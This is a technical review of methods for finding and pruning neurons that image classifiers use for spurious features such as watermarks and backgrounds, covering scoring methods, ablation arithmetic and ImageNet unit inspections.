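# Pruning neurons linked to spurious features in trained classifiers

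## Units, spurious features and what zeroing a unit does

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each image one label from a fixed list. If a feature of the training images, such as a watermark, a background or a coloured patch, often accompanies a label, the classifier may come to depend on it, and will then make mistakes on images where one appears without the other. One proposed repair is to find the neurons in the trained network that respond to the feature and set their output to zero, usually with no further training. Its success depends on how those neurons are found, how many must be zeroed, and what else they contribute to.

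*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of the problem. The researchers examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 object classes. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag near the bottom left corner, which nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse. The benchmark score did not reveal this reliance on the tag. The classifier reached an average precision of 80.45% on horses, against 81.60% for a deep neural network whose answers did not depend on the tag.

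The flawed classifier was an older type, a linear model on hand-designed image statistics, so it had no neurons to prune. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) adapts the case to a neural network in a sketch where one neuron responds to the horse and another to the tag. The repair turns off the tag neuron, but real networks rarely separate features this cleanly.

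A *unit* is one neuron of a fully connected layer or one channel of a convolutional layer. A channel outputs a grid of numbers because the same filter is applied at every position in the image. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) treats this grid as a single unit and removes all of it at once, and Linhardt and colleagues likewise scale it as a whole. A unit's *activation* is its output for a given image. To *ablate* a unit is to replace its activation with zero or some other constant and see what changes. *Pruning* makes the ablation permanent, and *soft pruning* multiplies the activation by a factor between 0 and 1.

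A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what defines the class. A *core feature* is part of what defines the class, such as the shape of a bird. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) describes core features as always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as ones that tend to appear alongside the object, as fingers do in pictures of band-aids. Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on the class, since water is spurious for a duck and core for a lake. An *artifact* is a spurious feature that is a visible mark on the image, such as a tag, a frame or a coloured patch. A *shortcut* is a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Many papers call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

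### The arithmetic in the last hidden layer

The last hidden layer feeds the output directly, and there the effect of a cut is easy to write down. For each class the network computes a score, the *logit*, and the class with the highest logit wins:

z = b + w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + … + wₙ·aₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢ is the weight from that unit to the class, and b is the constant bias term. Zeroing unit i removes wᵢ·aᵢ from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. Singla and Feizi measure a unit's importance by the average of wᵢ·aᵢ over images that the network assigns to the class. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) uses the same measure. With the weights and a set of images, one can therefore calculate the average change in a logit before zeroing any units. The change in accuracy is harder to predict because it depends on the gap between the highest and second-highest logits for each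 image.

Suppose a unit has weight 3 to the horse class. Its activation is 0.5 on ordinary images and 1.0 on images with the tag, so it adds 1.5 to the horse logit on ordinary images and 3.0 on tagged ones.

| Treatment | Adds to logit, ordinary image | Adds to logit, image with tag | Advantage due to the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of ordinary images (0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
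| Mean of a set with the tag on one image in five (0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Soft scaling by 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Two example images show how the treatments differ when the unit has no weight to the cat class. The first is an ordinary horse. The other units contribute 2.0 to the horse logit and this unit adds 1.5, so horse wins by 3.5 to 3.0. The second is a cat with the tag. The other units contribute only 0.5 to the horse logit, but the tag raises it to 3.5, while the cat logit is again 3.0, so the network wrongly predicts horse. All the treatments in the table correct this error. However, zeroing the unit makes the network misclassify the ordinary horse, by 2.0 to 3.0, and so does soft scaling, by 2.75 to 3.0. Replacing the unit's activation with either mean keeps the horse prediction correct. That prediction depended on the steady 1.5 that the unit supplied for every image, not on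 the tag, and the rest of the network had adjusted to that amount during training.

In this layer, zeroing a unit and replacing it with its ordinary mean differ by a constant, so raising the horse bias by 1.5 after zeroing would give exactly the same result as using the mean. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026), a study of neuron selection in small two-class networks, refits the output bias after each cut because pruning moves the effective decision threshold. When zeroing units lowers accuracy on a class, some or all of the drop may therefore come from the moved threshold rather than from lost information about that class.

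Setting a unit to its mean is not always better than setting it to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that clamping units to their mean did more damage than clamping them to zero, so they used zero throughout. A likely reason is that many units are inactive on most images, so their usual value is zero and they rarely take their mean value. The mean also depends on the images used to compute it, and getting the most convenient mean in the example above, 0.5, requires images known to be free of the tag.

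Research on language models has run into the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component and lists the alternatives: the mean, the activation from some other input (resample ablation), or the constant that increases the model's loss least (optimal ablation). *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes a pair of contrasting inputs, finds the midpoint between a unit's two activations, and measures how far from that midpoint an ablation pushes the unit. By this measure, zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero. With activations of 0.5 and 1.0, the midpoint is 0.75, and zero is three times as far from it as either real value. Zeroing the unit on an image with the tag therefore overshoots the value it has without the tag and puts it in a state that it has on neither kind of image.

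### Earlier layers and mixed units

Zeroing a unit in an earlier layer does not have such a simple effect, because the change has to pass through other units before it reaches a logit. Suppose an early unit has activation 1.0 and feeds a unit in the next layer with weight −2. As is usual, the second unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. On an image where its other inputs add up to 1.0, the second unit outputs zero, and zeroing the first unit raises that output to 1.0. On an image where the other inputs add up to −1.0, the second unit outputs zero both before and after. The effect of zeroing an early unit on the horse class therefore can't be read from any single weight, and one has to run the network or approximate the effect.

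There can still be good reason to prune in layers close to the input. Linhardt and colleagues found that these layers best separated skin-lesion images with a coloured patch from those without one. They suggest this is why methods that adjust only the last layer did poorly on some of their tasks.

The example also assumed that the unit responds to the tag and otherwise stays constant. A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, show one in a skin-lesion classifier that highlights the lesion when there is only a lesion, but shifts to the coloured patch when one is present. They also found units that respond mainly to patches or other irrelevant regions, and units that respond only to the lesion. Zeroing the mixed unit, or fixing it at any constant,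 removes its information about the lesion as well as the patch. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, say that silencing neurons directly would ruin performance, though they report no experiment on it. Experiments are needed to determine how often units are mixed and how much zeroing them harms performance.

### Measures and two recurring datasets

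Overall accuracy can hide both a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature and the damage done by pruning. With 20 equally common classes, pruning that affects only the horse class and lowers its accuracy by 40 points lowers overall accuracy by just two points. The loss is visible in *class accuracy*, the accuracy on images of one class. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among groups of images defined by both label and spurious feature.

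The standard test for worst-group accuracy is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of each class appears on its matching background, water or land, which leaves 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

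Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set, where most examples belong to the easy groups. The four group accuracies that Le and colleagues report for their standard network average 91.2% over the test set, but would average about 98% with the training-set weights. Worst-group accuracy after standard training also varies between papers that use ResNet-50, from the 60.0% above to 72.9% in Le and colleagues' runs, so gains are meaningful only relative to the same paper's baseline. The dataset also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out.

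The second recurring dataset comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose archive holds photographs of skin lesions. Some show coloured patches stuck to the patient's skin. Researchers use versions of the dataset that pose quite different problems. In the version that Le and colleagues use, 8,349 of 17,881 benign lesions have a patch and none of the 2,513 malignant ones do. Le and colleagues therefore pasted patches onto some malignant images for testing. Ahsan and colleagues describe a version with patches on 50% of benign and 0.5% of malignant images. Linhardt and colleagues use eight diagnoses instead of two, with patches on only 1.5% of the training images of one class, ordinary moles.

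Worst-group accuracy should be reported alongside another measure, because a low score can have causes other than a spurious feature. In Le and colleagues' experiments, the standard network correctly classified 64.4% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65.0% of those with a patch pasted on. If the patch were pulling malignant lesions towards "benign", accuracy should be much lower with the patch than without it. The poor result on malignant images is probably due more to their scarcity in training. On Waterbirds, by contrast, accuracy was much lower for waterbirds on land (72.9%) than for waterbirds on water (96.5%).

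Linhardt and colleagues measure the effect of an artifact more directly. They test the network on clean images, then on the same images with the artifact pasted onto every one, in all classes. Since nothing else differs, the gap in accuracy is due to the artifact or, occasionally, to the artifact covering part of the object. Accuracy on a mix of clean and marked images can be found by interpolation. For example, a network that scores 90% on clean images and 60% on marked ones would score 75% if half the images were marked. The gap has to be reported with the clean accuracy, because pruning that ruins the network also closes the gap.

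### Cutting, compressing and retraining

Most pruning research aims to save computation rather than remove spurious features. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) describes this work as removing redundant connections or neurons while maintaining performance, and contrasts it with removing the specific neurons behind spurious correlations. The ideal unit to prune for compression is one whose removal changes none of the network's answers, whereas removing a shortcut has to change the answers on images where the spurious feature is misleading. The fact that a network still performs well after losing half its units is therefore little evidence of whether a shortcut can be pruned from it.

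A second distinction, more important for interpreting the results, is whether any weights are retrained after the cut. A pure cut leaves all remaining weights alone, but many methods follow it with *last-layer retraining*, which fits a new final linear layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this as a repair in its own right, using a small dataset with groups of equal size. They argue that the network has already learned the core features. In their Waterbirds experiments, the final layer gave the background too much weight. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on ordinary test images to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network that had seen no birds on the wrong background in training, it rose from 38.4% to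 94%.

Retraining alone can account for a large gain. In Le and colleagues' reproduction, it raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. It also does some pruning, since 65% of the new last-layer weights were zero on Waterbirds and 96% on the skin lesions. Unlike zeroing, it can also raise the weights of units that carry core features. But it can lower accuracy on some groups. On the skin lesions, accuracy on benign images without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Retraining also needs enough labelled images. Ahsan and colleagues found that retraining a ResNet-50 on their skin-lesion set with 25 images per group lowered its worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 20.6%, while using 200 per group raised it to 73.0%.

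*NeuronTune* (2025) combines two steps, identifying the neurons that a spurious feature affects and then retraining the last layer. A gain from such a procedure does not show how much the choice of neurons contributed. Measuring that requires a control with the same retraining on the same images but no neurons singled out. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving the final layer unchanged, but they silence features computed from the activations rather than the network's own units.

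## How units are scored as linked to a spurious feature

To choose which units to prune from layers that may have hundreds or thousands of them, researchers usually score each unit for its link to the spurious feature and prune the highest-scoring ones. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of language models, describes any such reading of units as a set of inputs plus a rule that turns the resulting activations into one result per unit. Changing either the inputs or the rule can change the ranking. Some scores measure how strongly a unit responds to the feature, while others measure how much it contributes to the classifier's answer, so a unit can rank first on one and last on the other.

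### Activation contrast

The simplest score needs only a yes-or-no label for the feature on each image:

contrast = mean activation with the feature − mean activation without it

For a convolutional channel, researchers usually first reduce the grid of numbers to its average or its maximum.

A poor choice of comparison images can easily make this score misleading. Suppose copyright tags appear only on horse pictures, most untagged pictures show no horse, and a unit averages 1.0 on horses and 0 on everything else, with or without a tag. The unit's contrast for the tag is then close to 1.0, even though the tag has no effect on it. Comparing tagged horses with untagged horses reduces the contrast to zero but leaves fewer images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, warn that a comparison of means may be indecisive when samples are few. Pasting the artifact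 onto copies of the same images avoids both problems, but requires knowing what the artifact looks like.

Contrast also depends on scale, since a unit whose activations are all ten times larger gets ten times the contrast. Correlation corrects for this by dividing by the spread:

correlation = mean of (a − ā)·(c − c̄), divided by σ(a)·σ(c)

Here a is the activation, c is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the rest, a bar marks a mean, and σ is the standard deviation. Another score uses only the order of the activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts sentences by the activation of a unit in a language model and computes the average precision, which is highest when all the sentences about the concept come first.

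A few extreme values can also raise a mean. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists the words that activate each unit of a language model most strongly on average, and the words that activate it most consistently across contexts. In a conventional model, the two top-eight lists agreed for only 63% of units. Similarly, an image unit could have a high contrast if it fires very strongly on three tagged pictures but does not respond to the other hundred.

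In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit. They started with labels that fitted, then either deleted a random half of the positive labels or added random positives until there were twice as many. A reliable measure should score the altered labels lower. When half the positive labels were missing, the mean activation difference (the contrast above) fell noticeably for only about 60% of units. Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both tests.

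Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on any image with printed text, which is 1% of images, and 0 on the rest. Half of the images with text have the copyright tag. The unit's contrast is 1.0 for printed text and 0.995 for the tag, because text images without the tag barely raise the average activation on untagged images. Its correlation is 1.0 for text but only 0.71 for the tag. Ranking by contrast would therefore place this unit almost as high as one that responds only to the tag, and pruning it would also remove the network's response to shop signs and the numbers on buses.

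Rare features need many images, whatever the formula. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive error bounds for several measures. One is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the feature activates the unit more than a random image without it. With n images, of which a share ρ have the feature, the error exceeds the following value with probability at most δ:

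√( ln(2/δ) / (2·ρ·(1 − ρ)·n) )

With 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.03 if half the images have the feature. If one in a thousand has it, the bound is 0.43, which is useless for a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Searching many units loosens the bound further, because some will rank near the top by luck. Yan and Weng's bound for choosing among many labels for one unit divides δ by the number of labels, and the same argument applies to choosing among many units for one feature. For a layer of 2,048 units, this makes the bound about 1.75 times as large.

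### Encoding a feature and using it

Even an accurately measured contrast leaves open whether the classifier depends on the unit. Consider two units in the last hidden layer and the logit of one class:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation with the artifact | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean activation without it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight to the class | 0 | 3 |
| Average change in the logit due to the artifact | 0 | 1.5 |

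Contrast ranks A first by a wide margin, but pruning A does not change this logit. Unit B, which has the same numbers as the tag unit in the earlier example, raises the logit by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 when the artifact is present. A unit *encodes* a feature if its activation carries information about that feature. The classifier *uses* the unit for the feature if the feature changes the output by changing the unit's activation. Unit A encodes the artifact well, but the classifier does not use it for this class.

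In the last hidden layer, multiplying the contrast by the class weight gives the exact average effect on the logit. Earlier layers require an estimate or an experiment.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares the two kinds of score in a language model, for individual output dimensions of attention heads (the parts that move information between words). One score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer after zeroing the dimension. The other is how much knowing which of eight bins the dimension's activation falls into reduces uncertainty about the type of input. Calculating the second score doesn't involve changing the model. According to the paper, the two scores can disagree about the same dimension.

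Encoding can still matter when the classifier is going to change. Last-layer retraining sets new class weights and could give unit A a large one. Removing units like A may therefore help if the classifier is retrained after pruning, but it doesn't help if the classifier is only pruned.

### Dissection and written descriptions

*Network dissection* uses the position of a unit's response as well as its strength. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied it to VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at 1% of all positions across all images, and enlarged its grid to match the image. The positions above the threshold form the unit's active region. A separate segmentation model marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The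 score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the unit is active and the concept is present ÷ area where either is true

They sum the intersection and union areas over a held-out set of images, give each unit the label with the highest IoU, and leave out units with an IoU below 4% when they list the concepts found. IoU passes both of Oikarinen and Weng's tests because it falls when the unit fires outside the concept and when the concept appears without the unit firing.

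A unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector. One VGG-16 unit matched aeroplanes with an IoU of only 9.0%, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet, a collection of object photographs, with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Part of the reason is the fixed 1% threshold, which limits the IoU for any feature that covers much less or much more than 1% of positions. A tag that covers 1% of an image and appears in one image out of fifty takes up 0.02% of all positions. A unit active at 1% of positions can then reach an IoU of at most 2%, so a 4% cut-off would discard even the best possible tag unit. For water that fills 30% of all positions, the maximum is about 3.3%. For spurious features, comparing units with each other on the feature of interest makes more sense than applying a fixed cut-off.

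Dissection also depends on having the right concept in the list. A segmentation model trained on everyday objects is unlikely to have a label for a photographer's tag or a hospital's marks on an X-ray. If the true feature is missing, the unit gets the label of whichever listed concept overlaps with it best. Yan and Weng give the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier in which a unit labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A search for spurious units by label would miss that unit.

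Free-text descriptions remove the fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a method that takes the 15 images that activate a unit most and masks out everything except its active regions. It then searches for the description d that maximises

log p(d | regions) − 0.2·log p(d)

The first term is the probability that a person would describe those regions with d, and the second penalises phrases that people would use for almost any unit. Two models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 units estimate these probabilities. On four held-out networks, MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than the labels from dissection did. But its errors include calling brass instruments "noodle dishes", giving vague descriptions such as "similar color patterns", and failing to mention cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to both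 dog faces and cupcakes. The omission is the most serious error for pruning because it hides one of the functions that pruning the unit would destroy.

A description based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly also leaves out how the unit responds to all the others. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of a unit that fires on dogs and cats. Its strongest images all show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score, although the unit doesn't fire on a bear or a flamingo. Measures that use only the most strongly activating images failed Oikarinen and Weng's extra-labels test for every unit. Similarly, a unit whose top 15 images all contain tags may not respond to most of the other tags in the dataset.

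Labels also change with the images used to find them. Yan and Weng resampled the images 100 times and relabelled the units in a ResNet-50 each time. Dissection gave more stable labels than CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to words using a model trained on images and text. Yan and Weng suggest that information about position helps. Repeating the labelling before pruning takes little compute and shows whether a label is stable, though even a stable label describes only what the unit encodes.

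### Attribution on the foreground and background

Segmentation masks can also help to find units that depend on the background when no one has listed the concepts in it. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, did this on Waterbirds. For each unit and image they used Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the unit's activation among the pixels, and then computed

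score = average |attribution| on bird pixels − average |attribution| on background pixels

and averaged it over the training images. They call the result "spuriousness", although a *low* score marks a unit that depends mostly on the background. The score needs a mask of the bird in every image, which a segmentation model supplied, but no label for the type of background.

Because both terms are averages per pixel, the score can be positive even when most of a unit's attribution lies outside the bird. Suppose the bird covers 10,000 of an image's 50,000 pixels, and a unit has 40% of its attribution on the bird and 60% on the background. The average bird pixel then has more than two and a half times the attribution of the average background pixel, so the unit gets a positive score and stays in the network. Because the score uses absolute values, it also counts background that raises the activation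 the same as background that lowers it. Nor does it distinguish water that predicts the label from sky that appears behind both kinds of bird.

Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to score units individually. They rotated each network's activations at random, which mixes the units but keeps all the information, and then scored and selected the mixed units as before. For ResNet-50 and RegNetY, classifiers trained on small selections of mixed units did clearly worse than those trained on the original units, so in these networks the original units separate bird from background better than random mixtures do. Rotation made much less difference for DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Its scores also varied less from unit to unit than those of ResNet-50, and keeping only the units with the highest scores lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that DINOv2's units probably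 mix spurious features with other features.

The attribution here covers only the path from the pixels to the unit's activation, so unit A from the example could get an extreme score. This suited the experiment because Darbinyan and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the units they kept, and no unit had a class weight before that training. For a classifier that already has its weights, the score would need to be combined with a measure of how much the classifier uses each unit.

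### From clustered heatmaps to units

All the scores so far assume that someone knows what the spurious feature is, or at least which part of the image it is in. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, looks for shortcuts that nobody has noticed. It begins with a heatmap for every image of a class, showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. They compute these with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j in a layer divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

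Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ ) · Rⱼ

The contribution zᵢⱼ is typically the activation of unit i times the weight connecting it to unit j. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

The next step shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size to speed up the analysis. Spectral clustering then links each heatmap to the ones most like it and looks for groups with many internal links and few links between them. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links indicate the number of groups. Several small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called the *eigengap*, suggest well-separated clusters, and a person looks at the images in each cluster. The method clusters heatmaps instead of photographs because the classifier may use different parts of two similar pictures to label them.

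For the horse classifier, SpRAy produced four clusters: a horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment, and the tag in wide pictures. The tag probably fell into two clusters because resizing moved and stretched it differently in each format. SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that had seemed sound on horses. That network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the uniform blue padding at the edges of the image. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

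People still have to decide which clusters are anomalous. A tag is easy to judge, but whether a rider or a hurdle is a legitimate sign of a horse depends on what the classifier is for. For datasets with many classes, Anders and colleagues automated part of the search by ranking classes by how far apart their clusters are relative to the spread within each cluster. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, which repeats the horse analysis with current tools for explainable AI (XAI), recommends looking at several groupings first, since the most informative one varies with the problem. A shortcut that affects only a few images may not form a cluster in any grouping.

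LRP can link a cluster of images to the units to prune, because it computes the relevance of every hidden unit on the way back to the pixels. One can average each unit's relevance over the images in each cluster, summing over all positions for a channel, and rank the units by how much higher their average is in the tag cluster than in the cluster of ordinary horses. Subtracting the average for ordinary horses is necessary because the tagged images also show horses, so units for legs and manes have high relevance in both clusters.

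In the last hidden layer, with no bias term and the simplest LRP rule, a unit's relevance equals its activation times its class weight. Unit B would average 3.0 in the tag cluster and 1.5 among ordinary horses, a difference of 1.5, while unit A would get zero in both. In earlier layers, relevance is an estimate that depends on the propagation rule, and Anders and colleagues use different rules near the output, in the middle and near the input. They fit a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the artifact, then remove the direction it finds instead of turning their clusters into a list of units. That direction can involve many units.

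### Measured effect and Shapley values

The most direct evidence of use comes from ablating a unit and measuring the change. If V is some measure of performance,

effect of unit i = V(all units) − V(all units except i)

Bau and colleagues defined V as the accuracy of distinguishing one scene class from all the others. They ranked units on the training images and tested the ranking on separate ones, so that chance effects would not carry over. For ski resorts, the four units with the largest effect detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

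This ranking shows which units the classifier uses for ski resorts, but not which of them are spurious. Whether a house is a fair sign of a ski resort is a matter of definition, as with the rider. To find the units that a shortcut relies on, V has to involve the spurious feature. It could be the accuracy gap between clean and marked images, which Linhardt and colleagues use, considered together with the accuracy on clean images.

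Ablating one unit at a time misses units that can replace each other. Suppose two units respond to the tag and either is enough to turn a cat into a horse. Removing just one of them corrects nothing, so both get an effect of zero, although removing both would correct the error. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging a unit's effect over networks in which different sets of other units are already missing. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, define it for a network of n units as

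φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ over all sets S without i of [ V(S with i) − V(S) ] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where V(S) is the performance with only the units in S active, |S| is the number of units in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With the two tag units, let V be 1 if the tag causes the error and 0 if it doesn't. Adding the first unit to an empty set changes V from 0 to 1, and adding it when the second is already there changes nothing. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5, and so is the second unit's.

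Shapley values are also additive, so a unit's value for the accuracy gap between clean and marked images is its value for accuracy on clean images minus its value for accuracy on marked ones. The same ablation runs therefore show both how much the unit contributes to the shortcut and how much it matters to ordinary performance.

Exact calculation is impossible for a large network because the number of sets doubles with every unit, and the Inception-v3 network that Ghorbani and Zou study has 17,216 filters. They estimate the values by removing units in random orders and recording the change after each removal. They stop following an order once the network has practically ceased to work, and take further samples only for units that might still belong among the top 100. Each of these shortcuts reduces the computation roughly tenfold. They describe removal as zeroing filters but fix each removed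 filter at its mean output, so their values are not directly comparable with effects from true zeroing.

The average also includes many networks that have lost a large part of their units. Someone who plans to prune ten units does not need to know how a unit behaves in those networks, so ablating small groups of candidates together may be more informative.

A search that takes less computation can also narrow the set of units before ablation. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* studies a classifier trained on images with their class names printed in a corner. It first selects the 300 units, out of 1,024 examined, whose descriptions contain "text", "word" or "letter". It then ablates each of these alone and ranks them by the validation accuracy lost, so that units with the smallest loss are pruned first. Pruning in this order preserves ordinary performance, but it may not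 quickly reach the units behind the shortcut. The validation images come from the training set, where half of the pictures have the correct name printed on them. Ablating the text units the classifier depends on most is therefore likely to reduce accuracy most, so those units would be pruned last.

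## What inspections of ImageNet classifiers show about spurious units

Ranking units by their contribution to a class does not show whether each one responds to the object or to its surroundings. To find out, two research groups had people look at the images that activate the units of ImageNet classifiers. These classifiers assign photographs to 1,000 classes and are trained on about 1,300 examples of each.

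### Judging the top five units of each class

Singla and Feizi inspected the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They chose a network trained adversarially, meaning on images altered slightly to provoke mistakes. Units in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. Altering an image step by step to increase a unit's activation also produces visible changes, whereas in an ordinary network the changes look like noise. These altered images helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires.

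For each class, Singla and Feizi took the five units with the highest importance, measured as average activation times class weight. They rejected an earlier method, which picked units whose activation best predicted the network's mistakes, because a shortcut that gives the right answer on nearly every training image causes few mistakes.

Five paid crowd workers judged each pair of class and unit. They saw the five images that activated the unit most among those assigned to the class, with heatmaps and altered versions, next to a definition of the class and three example photographs. They said whether the highlighted region was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as spurious for that class if at least three workers chose a separate object or the background. Under an earlier definition, a spurious feature was anything one could remove without changing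 the label, so workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious unit. All five units were spurious for the space bar, miniskirt and seat belt classes. Spurious units were more common among those ranked fourth and fifth than among the top three, so inspecting more units per class would probably reveal more of them.

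The 232 classes were mostly ones with very high or very low accuracy, but *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) found that the result held across all 1,000. Of 5,000 pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. The paper also tested whether each unit highlighted the same thing across the 260 images from its class that activated it most. About 96% of core units passed, compared with 87% of spurious ones. For roughly one spurious unit in eight, the top five images were a poor guide to its behaviour on the rest.

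### One unit, many classes

The network has 2,048 units, too few for each of the 1,000 classes to have five of its own. Classes therefore have to share units, and the same unit can be spurious for one class and core for another. Singla and colleagues show a unit that appears to respond to mountains, which is spurious for the Alpine ibex, marmot and ski classes but core for mountains, valleys and volcanoes. Deleting it to stop the network from using alpine scenery to predict an ibex would also remove evidence that the network properly uses to recognize volcanoes.

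Even classes for which a unit is spurious can differ in how much they depend on its feature. Singla and Feizi tested this by adding noise to the image regions that a unit highlights and measuring the loss of accuracy in a second ResNet-50, one with ordinary training. Unit 925, which probably responds to water, was spurious for at least five classes:

| Class | Accuracy lost with noise on the unit's region (points) |
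|---|---|
| Red-breasted merganser | 3.1 |
| American coot | 3.1 |
| Black swan | 4.6 |
| Hippopotamus | 27.7 |
| Drake | 41.5 |

Each figure comes from 65 images, so a loss of 3.1 points corresponds to two images. Unit 925 was the largest contributor to the merganser class in the first network, yet adding noise to its region hardly changed the second network's results on mergansers. A unit's high rank in one network is therefore weak evidence that another network relies on the same feature.

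For the drake, noise on any core region lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points, which suggests that the ordinary network recognises drakes more by their surroundings than by the bird. Such comparisons can mislead, however, because the noise follows the heatmap, and a heatmap that covers more of the image receives more noise in total. On house finches, noise lowered accuracy by 24.6 points on a spurious region and 3.1 on a core one. When Singla and Feizi increased the noise on the core region until the totals matched, the drop for the core region rose to 60.0 points. Matching the totals also reversed the order for two other birds, the coucal and the jacamar, but not for the drake or the ostrich. However, it also concentrates stronger noise in a smaller area, which is a drawback.

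A spurious unit can also be useful. Singla and colleagues discuss a picture in which most of a matchstick lies outside the frame, and the network recognises it by the flame. But in another picture, a cloudy sky leads the network to label a fireboat as an airship. To see which case is more common, they took the 324 classes whose top five units included both core and spurious ones, and compared images the network wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly.

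In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images activated the spurious units more and the core units less, so the spurious units probably contributed to the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and the spurious units helped to distinguish real members of the class from images wrongly assigned to it. In the remaining 223 classes, the comparison did not distinguish between these two roles. Singla and colleagues conclude that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences and recommend checking each class.

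The way the images were selected may partly explain the figure of 84. An image is misclassified only if something raises the wrong class's logit, and if the core units have low activations, the spurious units are an obvious candidate. The comparison also omits any matchsticks that the network failed to recognize because there was no flame. More importantly, it compares activations without ablating any units. It supports the claim that spurious units exist and that classes share them, but it does not show how many errors pruning would correct or introduce.

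### Components in place of units

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue that single units are the wrong thing to inspect, partly because the top units of a class often duplicate each other. For the badger class, three of Singla and Feizi's five units had the same five top images. For the groom class, four units highlighted much the same thing, but crowd workers voted three of them spurious and one core. Three of those four decisions were three votes to two.

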